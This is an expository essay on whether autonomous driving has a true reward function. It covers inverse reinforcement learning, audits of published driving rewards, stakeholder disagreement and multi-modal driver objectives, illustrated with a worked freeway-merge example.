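# Whether driving has a true reward function, and what to do when drivers' objectives vary

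## Reward functions and how they are inferred from driving

A reward function for driving is a rule that gives a number to each moment of a car's behaviour, with higher numbers for better driving. Engineers need such rules for reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries out different ways of driving, usually in a simulator, and shifts towards whatever earns the most reward. Motion planners, the software that picks a car's path and speed for the next few seconds, often rank candidate paths by cost, which is a reward with the sign flipped. In both cases the numbers determine how the car drives, but nobody has a correct set to copy, since people drive without writing any down. Since the late 1990s researchers have therefore also worked on the reverse problem, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which looks for a reward function that would explain observed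 behaviour.

### Driving as a sequence of decisions

Driving is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each time step the car is in some *state*, which includes its own position and speed, those of its neighbours, the shape of the road and the route. It then takes an *action*, which the researcher can define coarsely or finely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes some systems where an action is a whole manoeuvre, such as changing lane or yielding, and others where it is a steering angle and an acceleration. A transition function gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as a turn signal that came on four seconds ago.

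A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let a policy run and it produces a trajectory, a string of states and actions, and the reward function attaches a number to every step of it. The sum of those numbers is the *return*. Researchers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the aim of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Most of the work that Li and colleagues survey trains a single car and counts everybody else on the road as part of its environment. On an empty road that costs nothing. Where two lanes meet it is a real simplification, since the other driver is making a decision too.

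The simplest reward functions are linear. The designer picks some measurable quantities, called *features*, multiplies each by a *weight*, and adds up the results. With three features:

reward per step = w₁ × progress + w₂ × gap to the car ahead + w₃ × jerk

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lurch, so w₃ is normally negative.

### A merge, scored twice

A driver comes down a ramp onto a freeway just as another car draws level in the nearest lane. The driver can speed up and merge ahead of that car, yield and merge behind it, or creep halfway into the lane to see whether the other driver makes room.

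Suppose the episode lasts six seconds, with one step per second and no discounting, and each feature ranges from 0 to 1 at every step. Progress is 1 at the speed limit, gap is 1 when the road ahead is clear, and jerk is 1 at the fastest change in acceleration the car can make. A second of hard acceleration into a tight space might have progress 0.9, gap 0.2 and jerk 0.5. With weights of 3, 1 and −1, the reward for that second is 2.7 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 2.4. The table gives each option's total reward over the six seconds, using made-up but reasonable feature values, first with those weights and then with the weights on progress and gap swapped.

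| Option | Progress | Gap | Jerk | Return with weights 3, 1, −1 | Return with weights 1, 3, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go first | 5 | 1 | 2 | **14** | 6 |
| Creep halfway in | 4 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 11 |
| Yield | 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 | **13** |

The road, the cars and the physics are the same in both columns. A car that maximises reward under the first set of weights, which might suit someone late for work, goes first. Under the second set, which might suit someone with time to spare, it yields. Doubling all three weights would double every return without changing the ranking, so only their relative sizes matter here.

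Creeping scores fairly well in both columns because none of the reward function's three features accounts for the way a car sitting across a lane line obstructs two streams of traffic. A designer who disliked this result would add a fourth feature with a negative weight and run the car again, and might then find another odd behavior to suppress.

### Why somebody has to supply the numbers

Published reward functions look much like this one but have more terms. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a typical current example. At each step, the car earns reward for distance covered along the lane and for speed, as a fraction of 80 km/h, and loses reward for straying from the lane centre. It also receives a bonus at the end for finishing the route or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The formula has no term for the gap ahead or for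 jerk. Merging with a metre to spare would therefore score as well as merging with room on all sides, provided the car's speed and position in its lane were the same and nobody hit anything.

Other designers give small bonuses for every step without a collision and penalize braking and jittery steering or throttle, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the open simulator CARLA. Most designs add all their terms into one number, according to a large survey cited in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026). *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) found that researchers arrive at these formulations largely by trial, with little theory behind them, and that retuning the parameters can produce a substantially different driver. The two columns of the merge table give a small example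 of such a difference.

Arora and Doshi use a freeway merge as the running example in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They try writing a reward for it by hand, giving +1 for an action near the junction that reduces the speed difference between the two cars and −1 for an action that increases it. This reward accounts for matching speeds but not for where the merging car ends up, so a driver who goes first and a driver who yields could earn the same score. Arora and Doshi acknowledge that keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind would take further tuning.

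In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng wrote that engineers adjust the reward function by hand until the behaviour looks right. The actual standard is therefore the engineer's judgement, and the reward function is an attempt to write it down. Abbeel and Ng added that although they could both drive competently, they did not believe they could specify a reward for "driving well".

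A designer can try to avoid specifying a reward function, but some judgement of better and worse driving tends to return in another form. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), AI agents write the code of the reward function, but their formal task still includes a fitness function that scores each finished drive. Imitation learning can skip the reward and copy human actions directly. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), this assumes that the expert's behaviour is optimal or at least good, so somebody has to choose the experts. A rulebook needs an answer for cases where two of its rules conflict, because the car will do something in those cases anyway.

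### Running the problem backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that a driver's behaviour is good, or nearly so, by the driver's own standards, and looks for a reward function under which that is true. This is the reverse of reinforcement learning, which finds good behaviour for a given reward function.

One observation of the merge narrows the range of possible weights but does not determine them. Suppose a driver goes first, and an analyst already knows that this driver's weight on gap is 1 and on jerk −1. Then any weight on progress above 2 explains the choice. Weights of 2.1 and 200 both fit, though a driver with a weight of 200 would take risks elsewhere that a driver with a weight of 2.1 would never consider. A reward of zero for everything also fits, but it is useless because all three options then tie for best. Watching the same driver in more situations narrows the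 range further if the weights stay the same across situations.

Stuart Russell introduced the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's actions in a three-page 1998 abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, partly to model human and animal behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They called the size of that set "degeneracy" and treated it as the key difficulty. To choose among the rewards that fit, they used a heuristic that favours one separating the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. They tested it on small artificial problems.

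The main argument for inferring a reward function instead of copying drivers' actions has long been that a reward function transfers better to new situations than a policy does. Weights inferred at one ramp are still meaningful at a ramp half as long, where a list of what to do at each point of the first ramp may be useless. Arora and Doshi argue more generally that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable without making the reward function any less useful.

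Abbeel and Ng applied the method to driving in a simple simulator. The car drove along a highway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the researchers drove it for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style the driver avoided collisions above all and preferred the right lane, while in the "nasty" style the driver hit as many cars as possible. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane.

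When a reward is linear in a set of features, a policy's expected return equals the weights multiplied by its *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until no weights put the demonstrator ahead by more than a small tolerance. Abbeel and Ng proved that the collection then contains a policy nearly as good as the demonstrator's on the demonstrator's own unknown reward, provided that reward is linear in the features. They noted that the procedure need not recover the reward itself.

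The learned cars reproduced all five styles, as judged by eye. Most of the weights also made sense. For example, the weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty style. The method, features and road were the same for both, but the weights had opposite signs because the driver had opposite aims in the two sets of demonstrations.

Four years later, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) studied real drivers and a different decision, the choice of route. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. Their model assumes that a route's probability grows exponentially with its return. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the route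 the model rated most likely shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that chose the fastest route. They called what they were learning the drivers' "collective utility function", and it used one set of weights for all 25 people at all hours.

### Where the answer key is missing

Abbeel and Ng's paper also contains an experiment without cars. It used a *gridworld*, a board of 128 by 128 squares on which a program moves around collecting rewards. Abbeel and Ng divided the board into 64 blocks, drew the reward for each block at random (nine in ten got nothing), and computed an expert that played the board perfectly. They showed the learning algorithm the expert's moves but not the rewards, then used the rewards to score the policy it learned. Because they had set the rewards themselves, they could state the policy's performance as a fraction of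 the expert's.

"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes experiments with five driving styles in a simulator. Abbeel and Ng never specified a true reward for any of the styles, and they said that they therefore could not report results against one. They instead provided videos and a comparison of feature expectations.

Recorded traffic is even less like the gridworld. A standard source is the Next-Generation Simulation (NGSIM) data for US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. According to *Modeling Human Driving Behavior* (2020), the recording covers about 640 metres of road, with five main lanes and a sixth for cars entering and leaving, for 45 minutes at ten frames a second. That makes 27,000 frames of drivers going first, yielding and creeping. An analyst can compute speeds, gaps and jerk from the positions of the cars. The data don't include the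 drivers' rewards, and asking the drivers would not have supplied them, since people find it hard to describe the trade-offs they make while driving, let alone put numbers on them.

This rules out the most direct test of an IRL method. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring inverse learning error, which is the difference in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. Researchers can calculate this in a gridworld, but for Highway 101 they have no true reward to use. They can check whether a learned reward predicts what drivers do next, as Ziebart and colleagues did with cab drivers, but in the merge example, weights of 2.1 and 200 on progress lead to the same prediction at that ramp.

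Abbeel and Ng use R* for the missing quantity, the true reward. In a footnote they suggested that for driving it is perhaps "personal happiness", and that the practical difficulty is expressing happiness as a function of the state of the road. The difficulty may not be only practical. The gridworld has an R* because Abbeel and Ng defined one, and it is not obvious what would determine R* for a driver on a ramp.

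The asterisk in R* also implies that driving has only one true reward. Suppose half the drivers at the ramp have the first set of weights from the table and half have the second. A designer who averages the two sets gets weights of 2, 2 and −1, which give returns of 10 for going first, 11 for yielding and 12 for creeping halfway in. A car with these weights would straddle the lane line, which no driver in either group would choose to do. We therefore need to settle whether driving has a true reward at all and, if it does, whether it has only one.

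## Whether driving has a true reward function

"True reward" has at least three meanings in writing about automated driving. It can mean the *driver's objective*, which is what a given driver is actually pursuing and what inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover. It can mean the *stakeholders' objective*, which is what the people affected by a car, inside or outside it, would want it to pursue. It can also mean the *evaluator's score*, which is the formula or panel's judgment used to decide which of two finished drives was better.

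In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, the expert maximised a reward function, the researchers graded the result with the same function, and there were no other agents whose interests could conflict with it. On a freeway ramp, the driver's objective, the interests of other drivers and the evaluation metric differ. A driver who is late wants to go first, but the driver in the next lane, who would have to brake, would rather the merging car yielded. A benchmark that counts only arrivals and collisions gives both manoeuvres the same score as long as the cars don't collide.

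### How people drive and how they want to be driven

To build a car that pleases its owner, an engineer might start by recording how the owner drives. This assumes that people want a car to drive as they do, which Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Fifteen students drove a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen along a 9.6-mile track, which included tasks such as merging between two cars on an expressway. They later returned as passengers, and the simulated car took them through some of the same tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own.

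Nobody told the students that one of the styles was theirs. To keep them from recognising it, the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed out the wobbles caused by the simulator's sensitive steering. The students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own driving. The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score, an average of measurements such as following distance and speed through a turn.

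Nine of the fifteen students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks, and the preferred styles were on average more defensive than the students' own (p = .0121). But on every task, between 80 and 93% of the students chose the style they *believed* was closest to theirs. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving. One student, riding through a replay of their own driving, said the car had left more room than they would have.

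The sample of fifteen students was small and young, and the significance test treated each student's choice on each task as a separate data point, giving about sixty. The students had to choose from four driving styles, which may not have included the one they wanted. The simulator didn't move, which may have weakened their sense of speed. The gap between the students' own style and the one they preferred also depended on the task. It was significant on two of the four tasks, and on another the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving.

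Later work has not settled whether drivers prefer a car that drives as they do or one that drives more defensively. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites two studies in which drivers preferred assistance systems that resembled their own driving and two in which all drivers preferred a more defensive style. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of how cars position themselves in their lane, found that only some subjects preferred their own style and that most preferred a passive style that adapted to oncoming traffic.

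If people want to be driven even slightly differently from how they drive, inverse reinforcement learning could recover the exact weights behind somebody's driving and still give an engineer the wrong reward for driving that person around. Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem either, since many of the students in Basu and colleagues' study would have asked for their own style and then disliked it.

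### What evaluators score

Anyone can look up an evaluator's scores, but that does not make one of them the true reward for driving. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* describes the ground-truth reward for driving as difficult to obtain directly, and uses the task success rate to measure how good a drive is. This is a sensible measure, but a car could succeed at every task and still frighten other people on the road.

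Published scores sometimes reward driving that nobody would want. The comfort score in Bench2Drive, a benchmark built from difficult traffic scenarios, is the share of frames in which the car's acceleration, turning and jerk all stay within bounds fitted to human driving. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, across twenty published methods, comfort falls as the benchmark's main driving score rises (r = −0.73). The method with the highest comfort score (51.51) had one of the lowest driving scores (30.47), while the methods with the best driving scores had comfort scores near 20. The bounds came from ordinary driving, but the scenarios often require hard braking or a sharp swerve, so a car gets its best comfort score by doing very little.

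*DriveCritic* (2025) reports a similar fault in EPDMS, the rule-based score of a benchmark called NAVSIM. In one example, EPDMS scores a needlessly slow drive above one that people would judge better, because the slow drive stays within a fixed lane-keeping threshold. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, uses expert ratings instead. The experts rate three possible five-second continuations of a critical moment from 0 to 10, and at least one has to score above 6. Several continuations can score well, which allows for more than one acceptable decision, although the standard is then the experts' taste.

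When these critics call an evaluator's score wrong, they are judging it by another standard, which is roughly what people want from a car. That standard is hard to write down.

### The case against a known true reward

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of why this is hard. It mostly uses *utility functions*, which score a whole drive, whether or not that score can be divided into rewards for each step.

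They begin by listing eight attributes that matter: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. A designer has to find every attribute, measure each one and combine them into a single number.

The reward function should also serve stakeholders, including passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and people who live along the road. The weight given to each group will differ between manufacturers, and even for a single car as it moves between regions with different driving cultures. Knox and colleagues conclude that the ideal might be many reward functions instead of one.

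The attributes also have units that don't convert into one another. Even a single attribute, obeying the law, involves fines in dollars, hours lost in court and possibly time in prison. Adding the attributes may be the wrong way to combine them even if the units matched. If a drive succeeds only when the car arrives *and* hits nothing, no weighted sum of a point for arriving and a point for not crashing can match that definition, because each point would have to be worth nothing without the other.

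Finally, Knox and colleagues had found no research on measuring how well a utility function serves its stakeholders. This part of the case has weakened since *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), which Knox co-authored, proposed a coefficient that compares a person's ranking of trajectories with a reward function's ranking. The coefficient runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete disagreement and needs no true reward. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to it raised their success rate at picking good reward functions for a small test problem by 41%. It measures agreement with one person's ranking, so it doesn't settle whose ranking to use.

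### Stopping halfway

Knox and colleagues also tried to define a few of the attributes themselves. Progress looks like the easiest to define. The obvious measure is the share of the route that the car covers at each step, and these shares add up to 1 over a completed trip.

They then imagined two ride services. One takes every passenger exactly halfway and stops. The other completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Their expected progress is:

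Always stops halfway: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Cancels half its trips: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The measure rates the service that cancels rides and the one that stops halfway as equal, but Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer the one that cancels for their own commutes. A passenger whose ride is cancelled is still at home and can make other plans, while one dropped off halfway is stranded. They suspect that a drop-off is generally worth least when it is far from both the start and the destination.

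A designer could switch to giving a single point for arriving. The services would then score differently, 0 and 0.5, but a drop-off one street short of the destination would count as just as bad as one ten kilometres short. A better measure would depend on what the passenger meant to do on arrival. Someone going to a drug store for urgent medicine loses much more from a failed trip than someone going there for a snack, and the car usually can't distinguish between them.

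Everyone in this example is sure which service is better. There is a plain fact about what passengers want, and the formula doesn't match it. The example is therefore good evidence that a true utility function would be hard to write, but it gives no reason to doubt that one exists.

### An audit of published rewards

To see how researchers had coped in practice, Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began. They studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the authors for missing details, and applied eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first five means the reward function has a problem, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

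| What the check looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Rankings that contradict human consensus | 7 of 9 reward functions ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance for risk | 0 of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes that a learner can exploit | No blatant catastrophes, but one car clung to the centre of the track |
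| Missing attributes | All 10 closely studied reward functions lacked at least one |
| Attributes that overlap | No tally |
| Tuning by trial and error | 8 of 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 closely studied papers |

Reward shaping means rewarding a learner for how it drives as well as for what the drive achieves. Designers use it because a reward that arrives only at the end of a trip gives a learner little feedback. The 13 papers used shaping to reward habits such as staying near the lane centre, steering straight, not changing lanes and, in one case, keeping the turn signal off. Each habit usually goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of those eight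 explicitly separated its shaping from its true reward.

The practice continues in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, which uses a lane-centre penalty. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes both hand-weighted terms and models that learn the reward from data as current ways to build rewards.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that shaping is hard to distinguish from true reward when nobody has stated the true objective. One of the two borderline papers included a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane. Some US states require this of drivers who are not passing, so the reward would reflect the law in those states but would be shaping elsewhere.

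To check how reward functions treat crashes, Knox and colleagues compared two drives. In one, the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. Nine papers gave enough information to estimate both returns, and in seven of them the drive that crashed had the higher return. For example, they estimated that the reward published with the CARLA simulator added 500 points for half a kilometre of driving and 3 for speeding up, and subtracted 2 for swerving fully out of the lane and 0.00002 for wrecking the car. At those values, a metre of progress outweighed tens of thousands of wrecks, and the drive that crashed scored 501 while the parked car scored 0.

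The eight authors who described their design process had all tuned their rewards by trial and error, much as Abbeel and Ng described in 2004. The resulting numbers depend on the learning algorithm and how long it trained, so they may fit one experiment and fail in the next. They are also poor evidence of what the designer values, since a crash penalty of −10 may only mean that −10 produced decent driving with that training setup.

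The audit is small, and deciding what counts as shaping takes judgement. Many of the returns depend on assumptions such as a one-kilometre route, although Knox and colleagues expected other assumptions to produce the same overall pattern. One of the seven rewards that favoured the crash was for a racing video game, where crashing matters less.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Ranking a crash below staying parked is a low bar, and a reward function can clear it while tolerating a great many crashes. To measure how many, Knox and colleagues used *indifference points*. If a crash is worse than staying parked and a successful trip is better, there is some probability of success, p, at which driving is worth exactly as much as not driving:

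G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the utility of each outcome. Suppose a reward function gives +1 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −10 for a crash. Then

0 = p − 10(1 − p)

and p is 10/11, or ten successes for every crash. To turn this into a distance, count the ten full trips and add half a trip for the one that ended in a crash midway. If each trip is 10 km long, the result is

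(10 + 0.5) × 10 km = 105 km per crash.

Under this reward, a car that crashes every 106 km is better than no car. A designer who wanted a million kilometres between crashes on the same trips would need a penalty of about −100,000.

Two of the nine reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash. Their indifference points were 1.02 km and 0.11 km per collision. The second function used almost the same numbers as the illustration, −10 for a crash and +1 for success, plus a small time penalty. But each trip was a crossing of a single intersection, about 20 metres long, so at the indifference point the car completed only about five trips per crash. The same crash penalty can therefore produce very different indifference points depending on trip length.

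For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far US drivers of various ages travel between police-reported collisions. For a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, they assumed that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this teenager would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine reward functions. That implies the teenager travels about 2,000 km per collision, roughly 20 times as far as the illustrative reward requires. Police reports miss minor bumps that a simulator would record, but that could hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

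Recent rewards can be just as lenient. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives +1 for reaching the goal and, for a collision, subtracts a number between 0 and 3 plus a tenth of the car's speed. At a speed of 10, the harshest collision penalty is −4. If we ignore the smaller terms and score a parked car at zero, four successful trips make up for one crash. The penalty varies at random during training, so the paper doesn't present any one value as the true one, but no value in the range would come close to the drunk teenager's standard on 10-km trips.

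Such leniency has a practical reason. A learner that crashes often and is penalized heavily for it may learn that doing nothing is best. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two earlier methods whose only reward was a penalty for collisions, and reports that the cars barely moved because nothing rewarded them for driving. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, or starting from a policy that already drives well. The lenient penalties would then be a training aid, and the designer would still have to choose the final penalty.

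### Where people agree

The audit depends on there being some truth about good driving. Knox and colleagues call a reward function flawed for ranking a crash above staying parked because they presume that any appropriate set of stakeholders would prefer staying parked. This gives them a partial ground truth, which orders some pairs of drives but not others.

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested how far such agreement extends in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They showed 65 experienced North American drivers pairs of simulated videos in which a car handled the same traffic situation in two different ways, and asked which was more reasonable. The drivers compared 1,682 pairs, with several people judging each. For 763 pairs (45%), more than nine in ten picked the same video. For 180 pairs (11%), the vote was 60 to 40 or closer.

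These shares are weak evidence about ordinary traffic, because Helou and colleagues deliberately included hard comparisons. Some of the disagreement is noise, since the videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something. But the researchers said they asked several people about each pair partly because preferences vary and "there is no objectively best way to drive."

People disagree about which driving actions are *acceptable*, as well as about which is best. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed every acceptable action for a car facing an obstacle. Their lists differed in 21% of cases with living obstacles and 19% with nonliving ones, where even one extra action counted as a difference. Agreement was lower for road hazards, where carrying on cautiously, steering around the hazard and stopping could all be reasonable.

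Benchmark designers sometimes drop the hard cases. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests automated judges of driving on 862 pairs, after removing those without a clear preference. This is a fair test of the judges, but a high score does not show how well they do on cases where people disagree.

A partial ordering can rule out bad reward functions, but it can't identify a single good one. Everybody at the ramp would agree that going first, creeping and yielding are all better than a collision. With a large enough crash penalty added, both sets of weights from the merge table rank a collision last, but one still sends the car ahead while the other makes it yield.

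### Putting prices on outcomes

Knox and colleagues suggest that measuring outcomes in money could solve the problem of units. A *financial utility function* would score a drive by how much it changes the expected net profit of everyone involved. Outcomes that have no market, such as injuries, would also be given prices, perhaps based on what people are willing to pay.

Governments already do this for deaths. The *value of a statistical life* is a price for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. $14.2 million is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date. Knox and colleagues cited the 2020 figure of $11.6 million.

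Economists routinely add such prices to the value of people's time. The department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) works through the example of a railway crossing where trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each and seven people have died in ten years. At $21.80 an hour and an average of 1.52 people per car, the delays cost $403,155 a year. At $13.7 million each, the deaths cost $9.59 million a year. By adding the two figures together, the department in effect treats one death as equal to about 628,000 hours of waiting, or 72 years.

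A reward function based on the same prices would be far stricter than any in the audit. If saving one person ten minutes earned 1 point, a death would subtract about 3.8 million points.

But somebody has to choose the prices, and the choices differ. When the department set its method in *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), it valued a statistical life at $9.1 million and told analysts to test their results with $5.2 million and $12.9 million as well. The department dropped the price of carbon dioxide from its guidance in 2025 to comply with an executive order, but California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), still uses $48 a ton. California also values an hour of a car traveller's time at $16.45 in 2021 dollars, or roughly $18.90 in 2024 dollars, while the federal value is $21.80. A financial reward function for a car in Los Angeles would therefore depend on which agency's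 prices the designer used.

An agency can answer the objection that units don't convert, because it can set official prices for converting them. The result is an evaluator's score backed by public authority. Such a score may be very good for a car to have, but it depends on a decision about how to weigh people's interests, and the agency could have decided differently.

### Nonexistent or only unknown

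Knox and colleagues advise researchers to define the true reward separately from any shaping, and they hope that somebody will eventually write one that passes all their checks. They never say that driving has no true reward, and most of their case is consistent with its having one. A long list of attributes, awkward units and the lack of a good way to compare candidates would make a true reward hard to find, even if there were exactly one.

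The variety of stakeholders is a deeper problem. Some of the variety comes from context, and Knox and colleagues point out that a single reward function could take the context as an input. It could then weigh progress more heavily for a passenger who needs urgent medicine, if the passenger chose to tell the car. This works formally for any fact the designer includes in the state, but it doesn't help when people disagree within one context. At the ramp, the merging driver and the driver in the next lane share the same road and moment, yet they rank going first and yielding in opposite orders. They have no joint ranking until somebody decides how much each driver counts. In that sense, the stakeholders have no single objective beforehand, and more data about either driver won't reveal one.

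Another doubt is whether a driver's choices fit any reward function of a given kind. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) makes this testable by deriving conditions that a set of observed choices must meet if the driver is maximising a weighted sum of safety and progress, and further conditions for a driver who *satisfices*, or settles for what is good enough. If the choices meet the conditions for a weighted sum, suitable weights exist, though the driver may be unable to state them. Otherwise, there are no such weights for any method to recover.

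In Helou and colleagues' 180 nearly even votes, each voter may have found the two drives about equally good and chosen more or less at random, or half may have firmly wanted the car to do one thing and half the opposite. The vote counts alone don show which. A single reward function that scores both drives the same would describe the voters well in the first case, but would be wrong about every voter in the second.

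## What it means for a driver's objectives to be multi-modal

In statistics, a distribution is multi-modal if it has more than one peak, or *mode*. Engineers also call a car multimodal when it combines several kinds of sensor, such as cameras and radar, but this section uses the statistical meaning. That meaning is still ambiguous, because papers on driving apply it both to the distribution of what drivers do and to the distribution of what they want.

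Suppose a camera records 100 drivers merging once each at a ramp, and 50 go first while 50 yield. The behaviour has two modes, but at least five accounts of the drivers' objectives would explain it.

| Account | What it would mean at the ramp |
|---|---|
| One reward, several likely trajectories | All the drivers want the same thing, but half of them can see the next car easing off and the recording doesn't show it |
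| One reward with several peaks | Every driver finds going first and yielding about equally good and creeping much worse |
| Different rewards in different drivers | Half the drivers put most weight on progress and half on the gap ahead |
| One driver switching rewards | Each driver puts most weight on progress in some moods and on the gap in others |
| One reward that takes circumstances as input | All the drivers share a rule that puts more weight on progress the later they are |

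Only two of these accounts, different rewards in different drivers and one driver switching rewards, involve more than one reward function.

### Telling the accounts apart

Drivers with the same objectives can act differently because their situations differ in ways the recording doesn't show. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a turn without a protected signal, where a car may wait, creep or proceed depending on subtle cues. In *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of ambiguity to hidden parts of the scene, interactions with other road users and unpredictable human behavior.

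A single reward can produce several kinds of trajectory even when everything is visible. Under Ziebart and colleagues' exponential model, a driver with the first set of weights in the merge table would go first 73% of the time, creep 27% of the time and almost never yield.

A single reward can also have several peaks. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes a driver turning left while a truck hides an oncoming car. When the car comes into view, the driver can accelerate and finish the turn or brake hard. Either action avoids a crash, but an intermediate speed may cause one. A reward for this turn has to be nonlinear in speed because it must be high at both extremes and low in the middle.

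Bıyık distinguishes this from a multi-modal objective by looking at rankings. Someone with one reward function may rank the aggressive turn above the timid one or below it, but should keep the same order each time. A dataset that reflects several reward functions can contain both orders. The accident ranks last in either order.

Noise makes this test harder to apply. If the two peaks are equally high, a driver with a single reward will choose between them more or less at random, so a set of such choices will also contain both orders. We need at least two merges per driver to distinguish this indifference from opposed preferences. If every driver is indifferent and chooses at random each time, about a quarter will go first at both ramps, a quarter will yield at both and half will do one of each. If half the drivers firmly prefer going first and half firmly prefer yielding, nobody will do one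 of each. Helou and colleagues' nearly even votes could likewise reflect indifference or opposed preferences, and asking each voter about several similar pairs of videos would help to separate the two.

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, define a multi-modal reward as a mixture. There are M reward functions, each with its own weights, and each answer in the data comes from function m with probability αₘ. The α's add up to 1, and nobody has recorded which function produced which answer. For two reward functions at the ramp this gives

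P(choice) = α₁ × P(choice | weights 3, 1, −1) + α₂ × P(choice | weights 1, 3, −1)

Myers and colleagues call each reward function an "expert", but an expert need not be a person. They reject sorting the data by person, partly because "a usually timid driver can drive more aggressively when in a hurry." Their formula therefore covers both a group of drivers with fixed but differing objectives and a single driver whose objective is drawn at random before each question.

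Real moods presumably last longer than that. Bıyık's switching model gives the driver a "preference mode" at each moment and includes parameters for how one mode leads to another. In his example, a driver slows down to let another car cut in, gets frustrated, and closes the gap the next time a car tries it. The switching model accounts for the order of these two events, which a mixture model ignores. If moods last about as long as a trip, a driver's choices when merging at two ramps on the same trip should agree more often than choices on different days. If each driver has one fixed objective, the time between merges shouldn't matter.

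When circumstances are treated as an input, a single rule gives different weights in different circumstances. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, write the reward as f(c) · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features in state s, c is the context and f is a fixed function that turns a context into weights. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) uses a reward of this kind to model route choice, and mentions trip purpose, weather and the traveller's characteristics as possible parts of the context.

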